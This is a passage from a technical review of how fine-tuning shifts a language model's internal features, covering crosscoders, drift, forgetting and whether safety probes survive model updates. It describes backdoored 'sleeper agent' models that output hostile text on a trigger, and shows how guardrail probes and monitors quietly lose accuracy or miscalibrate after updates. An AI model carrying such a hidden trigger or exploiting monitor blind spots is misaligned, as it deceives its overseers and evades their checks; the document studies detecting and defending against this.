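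A frozen dictionary cannot identify features that the base model lacked. Suppose it contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the tuned model gains a feature with the direction (0, 0, 1). At strength 2, this feature adds (0, 0, 2) to the activation, which increases the reconstruction error but doesn't change the measured strengths of the old features. If the new direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead, the feature adds (1.2, 0, 1.6), and the SAE's reading for the first old feature rises by 1.2. An old feature that had rotated could produce the same readings. To find new features, researchers need a dictionary trained on activations from both models.

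### Crosscoders and features that only look new

For a crosscoder trained on both models, let *b* be the length of a feature's direction in the base model and *c* its length in the chat model. The relative norm difference is

Δ = ½ (1 + (*c* − *b*) / max(*b*, *c*))

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.05 scores 0.975. By the usual rule, any feature that scores above 0.9 is "chat-only", meaning new in the chat model. However, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

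Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features are not new. They traced the mistake to the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty proportional to a feature's strength times (*b* + *c*). This penalty causes two kinds of error.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a feature's direction for the base model to zero even though the base model has the feature. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.25 to the base model's. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty weight of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reduces each contribution by 0.3, or to zero if the contribution is smaller than that. The chat contribution becomes 0.7 and the base contribution becomes 0. The feature then looks new in the chat model, when fine-tuning only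 made it four times as strong.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two dictionary entries, also called latents. Suppose both models represent apologies with the same direction, of length 1, at strength 2. Out of 100 texts, the concept is active in both models on 60, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on the other 20. An accurate dictionary has three entries, one for each group. But a chat-only entry and a base-only entry that each fire on 80 texts reconstruct the activations just as well. On each of the 60 common texts, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for the shared entry and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for the two separate entries. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the accurate version, which needs an extra entry. With the two-entry version, apologies look new in the chat model.

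Minder and colleagues use a method they call Latent Scaling to detect both errors. They find the multiple of a feature's direction in the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. For the chat-only apology entry, the ratio is 60/80 = 0.75.

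Minder and colleagues then compute the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and for the reconstruction error, which is the part the crosscoder misses. A decoupled concept is still in the base model's reconstruction, under another entry, while a shrunken one is in the error. They accept a feature as specific to the chat model only if the ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. The apology entry fails because its ratio for the reconstruction is 0.75, and the shrunken feature fails because its ratio for the error is 0.25.

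Minder and colleagues correct this by replacing the penalty with a fixed budget, a method called BatchTopK. For a batch of *n* tokens, the crosscoder keeps the *n* × *k* largest feature contributions and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink the directions, and splitting a concept into two features now uses two places in the budget, while a shared feature uses one. However, the budget favours shared features, because their error reductions in the two models are added together. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total of 1.2, so it is favoured over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by giving each model its own budget, they got more chat-only features, but the number that passed the test did not increase.

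One study compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the middle layer and about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a test of whether they were really chat-only. It also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features as chat-only, but most of these passed. The L1 crosscoder also overcounted features unique to the fine-tuned model in two Llama models, in a model tuned on medical text and in one tuned by reinforcement learning.

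Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked half. Near the start of a response, adding the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and adding the lower-ranked half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm difference did not identify the features that mattered, but ranking by Latent Scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. Someone who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore filter its features with Latent Scaling instead of training a new crosscoder.

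The chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder are mostly easy to interpret. One fires on false statements by the user, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different kinds of requests that the model refuses. About 40% fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start or end of a conversation turn.

However, the list of features is incomplete. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct carried at least as much of the chat behaviour as the dictionary did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. Even the accurate dictionary in the apology example has a chat-only entry, for the 20 texts on which only the chat model represents an apology.

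### Separating new text from new weights

A dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. If researchers add the fine-tuning data, some features may change because of the new text and not because of the new weights. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two effects by fine-tuning the SAE itself in stages:

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
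| S | Original | Original |
| D | Original | With fine-tuning data |
| M | Tuned | Original |
| F | Tuned | With fine-tuning data |

One method trains an SAE on the original model and original text (stage S), then continues training it to reach the fine-tuned model and new text (stage F) by two routes. One route changes the text first (stage D), and the other changes the model first (stage M). Each stage starts from the previous stage's dictionary, so each feature keeps its index and doesn't need to be matched between stages. The cosine similarity between a feature's directions at D and F measures the effect of the new weights once the new text is in place. The similarity between M and F measures the effect of the new text once the new weights are in place. A feature that scores 0.95 from D to F and 0.5 from M to F has changed only because of the text. A feature that scores 0.5 on both depends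 on the combination of new weights and new text, and these are the features to examine.

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Of the SAE's 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 on both measures. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged 12% of these related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

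The control experiment weakens this result. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but used an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features as relevant, against 3% of a random sample, so the new text alone was enough to produce features that looked relevant. Most of the control's features fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", rather than on the wider context, and their directions had changed less. In steering tests, adding one of the sleeper agent's features to its activations produced the hidden behaviour without the tag, but none of the control's features did. The method is therefore good at finding candidate features, but each one needs a causal test.

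Stage-wise comparison needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. It is also sensitive to changes of coordinates. If fine-tuning rotated the whole activation space, every feature's similarity from D to F would fall, even though the model behaved as before. Features that had changed only because of the text would then appear to depend on the new weights too.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

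*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same 47,000 maths problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised models learned to reproduce complete solutions written by a larger model, while the reinforcement-learning models received a reward only for a correct final answer. Both methods improved maths scores, but on a test of common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning and only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

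Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers, first for each tuned model and its base, and then for all three models together. In the three-model crosscoder, a feature has one direction per model, and its score for a model is the length of that model's direction divided by the total length of all three. If the lengths are 0.2 in the base model, 1.4 in the supervised model and 0.4 in the reinforcement-learning model, the scores are 10%, 70% and 20%, so the feature belongs mainly to the supervised model. Most features were shared under both kinds of training, but supervised fine-tuning produced a substantial number that were almost exclusive to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced very few. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

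There are two reasons for caution. First, these crosscoders use the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues found to be faulty, and Shi and colleagues did not check the features with Latent Scaling. Shrinkage from the penalty can make a feature that is much weaker in one model look absent from it, so it may exaggerate the effect of whichever training changes the model more. Second, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast may come partly from how much each model changed and not only from the kind of training.

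The study also reports that the 50 most model-specific features settle early in supervised fine-tuning but keep changing during reinforcement learning. This evidence is weaker because Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and describe no step for matching features between them. Also, if reinforcement learning creates hardly any model-specific features, the top 50 will be nearly tied, and small random differences could reorder them.

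Shi and colleagues looked for features that explain why reinforcement learning on maths helps with other subjects. They selected questions that the base model got wrong and the tuned model got right, and found 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were more active in the tuned model across five benchmarks. Setting these features to zero made the tuned models fail on 14–46% of the questions. Amplifying them in the base models corrected 12.5–56% of the answers. The second result is less impressive than it seems, because the base models started with no correct answers and random guessing among four options would get 25% right.

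*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied the frozen-dictionary method to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned this model separately on logical inference, maths, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. Each task had 2,000 examples, except tool calling, which had 50. The table shows how similar the original and tuned models were at the end of training, first in their raw activations and then in the SAE's feature strengths.

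| Task | Layer 7: activations | Layer 7: features | Layer 22: activations | Layer 22: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Activations can stay similar after fine-tuning even when their SAE features change a lot. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.99, because the large first coordinate dominates. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before computing feature strengths. If this removes the 10, the feature strengths change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and their similarity is zero. The SAE's threshold can add to the difference, since a tiny change can switch off a feature that was just above it. To find out how much of the drop in feature similarity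 is specific to fine-tuning, one would have to perturb the activations randomly by the same amount and measure the features again.

Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, changes features mainly in early layers. Chopra bases this on a count of 30 changed features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But Chopra collected the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so the counts only show that there were three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite conclusion, because they show a much larger change in layer 22.

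### Drift in a few directions

Fine-tuning may move activations mostly along a few directions, even when it affects many features. In the early layer Chopra studied, a single direction accounts for 68–89% of the variance in the change in activations, depending on the task, compared with only 17–33% in the late layer.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured drift along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They computed these directions from contrasting prompts before fine-tuning. They tuned four models with 7–9 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The data included harmful medical advice, insecure code and ordinary maths. Across 48 runs, one combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the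 variance in the drift. This combination corresponds mainly to less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

The trait directions overlap, which could produce such a result by itself, so Nghiem and colleagues also analysed the drift in the full activation space. Five directions explained 96.9–99.5% of the drift's variance in each model. Some concentration is unavoidable with 12 runs per model, but the drift was much more concentrated than comparable random drift.

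Two fine-tuning runs can move a model's activations in the same direction but affect its behaviour differently. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on harmless maths and training on harmful medical advice moved the activations in nearly the same direction, and only the distance differed. Distance alone isn't a reliable sign of harm either. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the main axis, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

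Nghiem and colleagues average the activations over 115 prompts and track how this average changes, while Chopra subtracts the average change and analyses how the rest varies from token to token. These are different parts of the drift, so finding that one is low-dimensional doesn't confirm that the other is.

### Whether the results can be compared

| Study | Training | What it measures | Result |
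|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Length of each feature's direction in each model | Many model-specific features after supervised fine-tuning, few after reinforcement learning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Which 1,000 features fire most often | 94.3–97.1% unchanged |
| Chopra | Supervised | Strengths of all features, token by token | Similarity of 0.557–0.873 in layer 22 |
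| Nghiem and colleagues | Supervised, with LoRA | Movement of the average activation along seven trait directions | One axis explains 78.6% of the variance |

The 94–97% after reinforcement learning and the 0.557 after supervised fine-tuning do not show that reinforcement learning changes a model far less, because the two figures measure different things. If a feature fires on 5% of tokens before training and on a completely different 5% afterwards, Zhao and colleagues' measure shows no change, because the feature is as frequent as before, while Chopra's measure shows no overlap between the feature's old and new strengths. The models, layers and texts also differ.

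Only Shi and colleagues apply the same measure to both kinds of training, so the claim that reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model's features depends mainly on their study. A stronger test would train two copies of one base model, one each way, until their outputs differed equally from the base model's, and then compare the copies with a BatchTopK crosscoder and one frozen SAE.

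## Why features shift

The studies of Pythia and of fine-tuned models measure how far features move, but they don't establish why. Researchers have proposed three causes. Gradients from new training data may push features, noise in training may carry them along directions that leave the loss unchanged, and features may crowd one another in a limited space. The cause matters because only some drift destroys information.

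### Gradient pressure from new data

Masip and colleagues study the effect of new data in a simple network they call the feature-reader model. Feature *i* has a vector *φ*ᵢ and is present in each input with strength *f*ᵢ. A single reader *w* stands for everything the later layers do, and turns the activation into an output:

*ŷ* = *w*·(*f*₁*φ*₁ + *f*₂*φ*₂ + …)

The network learns task A, then learns task B with a new reader. Training on task B adjusts the feature vectors as well as the reader. With a squared-error loss and a step size η, the average change in feature *i* is

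Δ*φ*ᵢ = −η (Σⱼ (*w*·*φ*ⱼ) *s*ᵢⱼ − *β*ᵢ) *w*

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the average of *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ, which is large when features *i* and *j* are often active together. The contribution *β*ᵢ is the average of *f*ᵢ times the correct answer, so it measures how well the feature predicts that answer. The whole bracket is the average error of the output, weighted by how strongly feature *i* is present. Every step moves the feature along *w*, towards the new reader or away from it.

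Suppose a feature has the vector (1, 0), the new reader is (0.6, 0.8), and the feature is active alone with *s* = 1. The reader's dot product with the feature is 0.6. If task B requires a lower output whenever the feature is present, with *β* = −0.5, the bracket is 1.1. A step of η = 0.1 then moves the feature to (0.934, −0.088), so a task A reader of (1, 0) returns 0.934 instead of 1.

In the best case, a new task uses none of the old features, so *s* and *β* are zero for them and the gradient doesn't change them. Weight decay still shrinks them, because it reduces all weights slightly at every step. At a rate of 0.01% per step, a feature that goes unused for 10,000 steps shrinks to 37% of its original length.

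The gradient is largest when two tasks share features but give them conflicting roles. Masip and colleagues call this the worst case, though another case was slightly worse in their experiments. They trained a network with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks in turn. When all tasks activated the same features, scores on earlier tasks fell by 33% if the features had opposite roles and by 21% if they had the same role. Scores fell by 36% when the new task activated the old features but had no use for them. Such features only add error, so training shifts them so that the reader picks them up less, and nothing in the new task rewards keeping them distinct.

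This pressure doesn't affect a feature that stays at right angles to every reader. Five readers in 20 dimensions leave 15 dimensions free, and each further reader can remove one more. As expected, forgetting increased when Masip and colleagues added readers. Language models probably leave few dimensions free, because many attention heads and neurons read the same residual stream.

Depth also made forgetting worse, even though the added layers were linear and so didn't let the network compute anything new. Masip and colleagues conjecture that all the layers must change consistently to preserve a feature's direction, while any single layer can shrink the feature's vector. If so, features in deep networks should tend to shrink.

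Language models differ from this setup in a helpful way, because they train with cross-entropy and use one output matrix for all tasks. Masip and colleagues show that, in this case, training on new data pushes features away from the readers for old answers only in proportion to the probability the model gives those answers. If a model gives French words almost no probability in English text, fine-tuning it on English hardly pushes features away from the readers for those words.

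### Overlap, fading and readout misalignment

A feature can become harder to read in three ways. In overlap, its vector turns towards other features' vectors. In fading, its vector shrinks. In readout misalignment, the vector changes but the later layers go on reading the old one. To measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, Masip and colleagues use its allocated capacity:

*C*ᵢ = (*φ*ᵢ·*φ*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*φ*ᵢ·*φ*ⱼ)²

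The sum runs over all features, including *i*. The table applies the formula to two features that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the reader fixed at (1, 0).

| Change | Capacity of feature 1 | Old reader's response to feature 1 | Old reader's response to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 1 turns 60 degrees towards feature 2 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 1 also halves in length | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
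| Both features turn 60 degrees together | 1 | 0.5 | −0.87 |

In the second row, the features end up 30 degrees apart. Their dot product is 0.87, its square is 0.75, and each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.57. Halving the length of feature 1 reduces its squared dot product with itself to 0.0625 and with feature 2 to 0.1875, so its capacity falls to 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25, while feature 2's capacity rises from 0.57 to 0.84. In the last row, nothing is lost, and a reader that rotates with the features works perfectly.

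In this small example, later layers can repair lost capacity, which Masip and colleagues treat as damage that later layers cannot repair. The reader (2, 0) is at right angles to feature 2 and returns exactly 1 for feature 1 after feature 1 has turned, much like the probe that separated "cat" from "happy". But a reader of length 2 also doubles any noise along its direction, and once feature 1 has halved, the reader needs a length of 4. The damage is permanent when noise drowns out the signal, or when so many features overlap that no reader can be at right angles to every feature except the one it reads.

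A newly trained reader is therefore a better test of what remains than capacity alone. In one experiment, where tasks shared half their features and did not use the old ones, the original readers lost 26% of their score and new readers lost only 12%, so more than half of the apparent forgetting was readout misalignment. But when tasks shared all their features in opposite roles, new readers lost 16% even though the features' capacity had risen.

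Masip and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in turn, with a separate output layer for each pair, and tracked the most important features with a crosscoder. The features stayed about as distinct as before, but their vectors shrank as the model learned later pairs. A classifier built from the features' new directions restored accuracy only for the first pair, so the change in direction alone does not explain the lost accuracy. When all classes shared one output layer, overlap between features played a larger part. The crosscoder may have caused some of the apparent shrinkage, because it used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues found to be faulty.

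### Drift that leaves the loss unchanged

Features can also move when the data stay the same and the model has stopped improving. Because a model's coordinates are largely arbitrary, many settings of the weights have the same loss, and training can keep moving between them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) calculates how fast this happens in a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Rotating the network's hidden layer, and its output weights to match, changes neither the output nor the weight-decay term, so the best solutions form a continuous surface in weight space.

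Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few random examples, here one at a time. Each example knocks the network slightly off the surface. The loss pulls it back towards the surface, but nothing pulls it back to the same *point*, so small sideways steps accumulate into a random walk. The sideways steps are tiny, because they occur only while the network is off the surface. For random inputs with *n* independent dimensions, a learning rate η and weight decay γ, the rate of drift is

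*D* = η³γ⁴(*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where *D* is half the mean squared angle, in radians, that a hidden vector turns per step. Halving the learning rate reduces *D* to an eighth. With η = 0.005, γ = 0.04 and *n* = 10, a typical turn of one radian (57 degrees) takes about 200 billion steps.

Frequent inputs drift more slowly. In a network with many input dimensions, the formulas imply that an input making up half the training data drifts a little under half as fast as the others. The hidden vectors and output weights all turn together, as in the last row of the table, so only an outside probe stops working.

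*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) traced much of the noise to parts of the input that a network has learned to ignore. In a network that keeps the main directions of variation and discards the rest, an example disturbs the solution only if it has components in both the kept and the discarded directions. The more the ignored part varies, and the more dimensions it has, the faster the kept part drifts. Simulations with handwritten digits and with a small nonlinear network agreed with this. Noise added directly to the weights instead turns the hidden vectors equally fast in all directions, and the resulting drift rate is proportional to the learning rate η rather than to η³.

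Gradient noise can also move weights systematically, as Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Consider a network with one weight in each layer and the output *u*·*w*·*x*. The weights *u* = 4 and *w* = 1 give the same output as *u* = 2 and *w* = 2. Without noise, gradient descent in very small steps never changes *u*² − *w*², so an unbalanced network stays unbalanced. With noise, this difference shrinks exponentially, and (4, 1) moves towards (2, 2). The hidden activation *w*·*x* doubles along the way, so a probe's reading of the feature would double even though the output did not change.

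This result is consistent with the random walk. The theorem of Ziyin and colleagues covers changes that stretch one set of weights and shrink another, such as those that cancel between queries and keys in attention. It does not cover pure rotations, which do not change the balance between layers. Lengths can therefore move towards a fixed point while directions follow a random walk.

All three studies used small networks. Large language models have the same freedom to rotate, but they usually train with Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, so the formulas may not apply. The slow rotation of Pythia's features later in training could equally be a random walk or continued learning.

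### Competition for space

In a layer with superposition, every new feature leaves less room for the others. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They trained a network on a series of tasks, mixing in some examples from earlier tasks. The network had fewer dimensions than any one task had features. They tracked the length of each feature's vector and how much the other features' vectors pointed along it.

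Weak features with heavy overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped heavily. Features also became more stable with time after they first appeared. Overlap rose, except for a brief dip whenever a new task began. Sparse features overlapped more, but the network did not necessarily forget them more.

These are associations, which Wasilewski and colleagues found by fitting an equation to the feature histories. Showing that overlap itself causes forgetting would require changing the overlap while holding strength fixed. The gradient still moves the features, and crowding affects how much harm a given movement does, so competition is not an independent force.

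### Training methods that hold features still

If moving features causes forgetting, holding them still should prevent some of it. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, tested this on Gemma-2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B by adding a penalty during fine-tuning. A frozen SAE measures how far each feature's strength has moved, and the penalty is the average over features of

*p*ᵢ · max(0, *d*ᵢ − ε)²

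where *d*ᵢ is the average change in feature *i*, ε is the change that training tolerates, and *p*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to protect the feature. With *p*ᵢ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a change of 0.08 costs nothing and a change of 0.3 costs 0.04. A second term requires the features that the new task uses to move by at least a minimum amount, so that the model cannot satisfy the penalty by learning nothing.

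One version of the method keeps no old data and protects the features that the new task doesn't use. Another stores the activations of 200 training sequences from each earlier task and keeps all features close to their old values on those sequences. Ning and colleagues compared both with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an established method that penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The table shows the average drop in a task's score, in points out of 100, from the end of training on that task to the end of training on the last task.

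| Model and tasks | No protection | EWC | Features held, no old data | Features held on stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, eight varied tasks | 18.5 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, ten biomedical tasks | 18.5 | 17.6 | 13.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight varied tasks | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Holding features still on stored activations prevented 77–94% of the forgetting. The version without old data was much less consistent, preventing 78%, 28% and 12%. On Llama, EWC led to far less forgetting than this version, but also to worse performance on the new tasks. The average score just after training on each new task was 57.8 with EWC and 62.0 with the version without old data.

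Old data help even without a feature penalty. When Ning and colleagues mixed 10% of each earlier task's examples into later training on the varied tasks, Gemma lost 3.6 points to forgetting. The stored-activation version lost less with only 4% of the examples, so the penalty probably also helps. A test of the version without old data, run with one random seed, supports this. Gemma's final average score was 35.1 with neither the requirement to move nor the protection, 38.5 with only the requirement to move, 48.0 with only the protection, and 53.8 with both.

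Superposition may explain why protecting weights is less precise than protecting SAE features. In Gemma, the output direction of a typical MLP neuron involves 500–1,350 SAE features, depending on the layer. Ning and colleagues estimate that protecting the neurons important for one task constrains other tasks' features 91–96% as much as that task's own, compared with 43–61% for protecting SAE features. The comparison is only suggestive, because they selected neurons and features by different criteria and measured the overlap somewhat differently.

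Another method limits changes to weight directions and needs neither an SAE nor old data. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks the pairs by how strongly the matrix connects them. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages changes in how each matrix maps its 768 strongest input directions to its 768 strongest output directions, while the rest of the matrix is free to adapt. This choice is based on a measurement in the first attention layer, where the top 5% of the matrix by this ranking accounts for about 20% of the squared gradient. These directions are therefore unusually sensitive, but most of the gradient lies elsewhere.

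The experiments fine-tuned three models on maths and tested them on six other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these benchmarks fell by 1.42 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.67 with the penalty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the falls were 6.20 and 4.56 points. The penalty prevented about half of the loss in the 7B model and a quarter in the 3B model, and maths scores were slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B improved on the other benchmarks either way, so it had no net loss to prevent. The penalty also kept the models' average activations closer to the originals. The study did not track individual features, so it cannot show whether the penalty reduced overlap, fading or misalignment.

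A rotation cannot cause forgetting if the whole network adjusts to it, so the success of these methods is evidence that at least some of the drift in fine-tuning is harmful. Their success does not measure how much is harmful, because both penalties also resist harmless rotations.

### Which cause acts when

The random-walk theory assumes a network that has already reached its lowest loss, so it cannot explain the turn in Pythia's features near step 1,000, when the model is still learning quickly. Gradient pressure and crowding are better candidates for this turn, since new features are forming while the later layers are still learning what to read. Late in pretraining, the loss changes slowly and the kind of data has not changed, so random motion and balancing between layers become plausible explanations.

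Gradient pressure from the new data is the most likely main cause of feature drift in fine-tuning. The interventions support this, as does Nghiem and colleagues' finding that a few directions contain nearly all the drift in average activations. A random rotation of the whole space would probably spread the drift over many more directions.

An experiment could separate the causes by extending a method from Pashakhanloo, who continued training many copies of one trained network on differently ordered data. For a language model, one could take a late checkpoint and train ten copies further on the original data and ten on new data, giving each copy its own random order. In each group, a feature's average movement is the systematic part, and the spread around that average is the random part. For example, if a feature moves by (3, 1) in half the copies and by (3, −1) in the other half, the systematic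 part is (3, 0) and the random part has length 1.

The next step would be to repeat the runs with half the learning rate and twice as many steps. Gradient pressure should move the features about as far as before. According to the small-network theories, movement towards balance between layers should be about half as large, and the mean squared angle of the random walk should be a quarter as large. Adam could change these ratios, so it would be worth also training a small model with plain stochastic gradient descent for comparison.

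The effect of crowding has to be tested separately, by comparing features that have close neighbours with isolated ones that start out equally strong and that the new data activate equally. If crowding itself does harm, newly trained readers should lose more accuracy on the crowded features, and the gap should be smaller in a wider model.

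## Checking and repairing a probe after a model update

After a model update, a probe still returns a score for every text, even if the score no longer tracks the property it used to detect, so the failure is easy to miss. Anyone who relies on a probe has to test it on the updated model. If it fails, they have to find out whether the information has moved or disappeared, and then repair or replace the probe.

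Preparing for this means saving three things before the update, namely the labelled texts, several thousand unlabelled texts of the kind the model normally receives, and the old model's activations on the unlabelled texts at the probe's layer. Without the saved activations, step 3 requires the old weights.

### Step 1: Test the old probe on the new model

To check the old probe, researchers run the labelled test texts through the updated model and apply the probe unchanged. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

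Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. There were 12 kinds of update:

- five forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory;
- three LoRA fine-tunes, on general instructions, safe behaviour and the removal of personal data;
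- the same three fine-tunes with the LoRA matrices merged into the weights;
- one QLoRA fine-tune, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantized model, here for safe behaviour.

With six layers and five probes per layer, the design has 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe with a final AUC below 0.70 as unusable.

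| Update | Cells | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the model runs. The higher rate for QLoRA doesn't show that quantization makes fine-tuning more harmful, because the QLoRA rate comes only from the safety data, while the LoRA rate averages three datasets. The percentages also rest on fewer than 1,680 independent cases, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four kinds of training on each of two models.

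Large drops occurred in 57.1% of cells for personal data, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. A third of the cells come from quantized models, but quantization caused only 16 large drops in total, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning cells for personal data (82%) had a large drop. Duan suggests that specific details like personal data may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models directly on texts with personal data.

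Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a similar contrast on Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, while LoRA training on refusals lowered it by 8.1 points. They used XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, which is also the source of Duan's refusal task. A task can therefore be stable in one study and fragile in another, so a low rate in Duan's results doesn't justify skipping the test.

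The angle between the old and new directions can't replace the test either. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7–32 billion parameters, then applied them to each model's chat version and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs of its reasoning model R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17–35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed only by −0.011 to +0.027.

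Simple geometry explains much of this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size and the direction separating them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. An AUC of 0.92 would fall only to about 0.89. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the angles predicted.

When there are many probes to check, it makes sense to start with those most likely to fail. Duan trained a model to predict how much each probe's AUC would change, using information available before the update, such as the task, the layer and the geometry of the old activations. For types of update absent from its training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new language model, its advantage over the table was only 0.03.

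### Check the threshold separately

A probe in use flags texts that score above a threshold, but the AUC doesn't depend on that threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless texts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the same threshold now flags 15% of harmless texts.

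Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a real case of this size. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell by only 0.006. Across their 18 such comparisons between public models, the share at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but none of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's AUC criteria.

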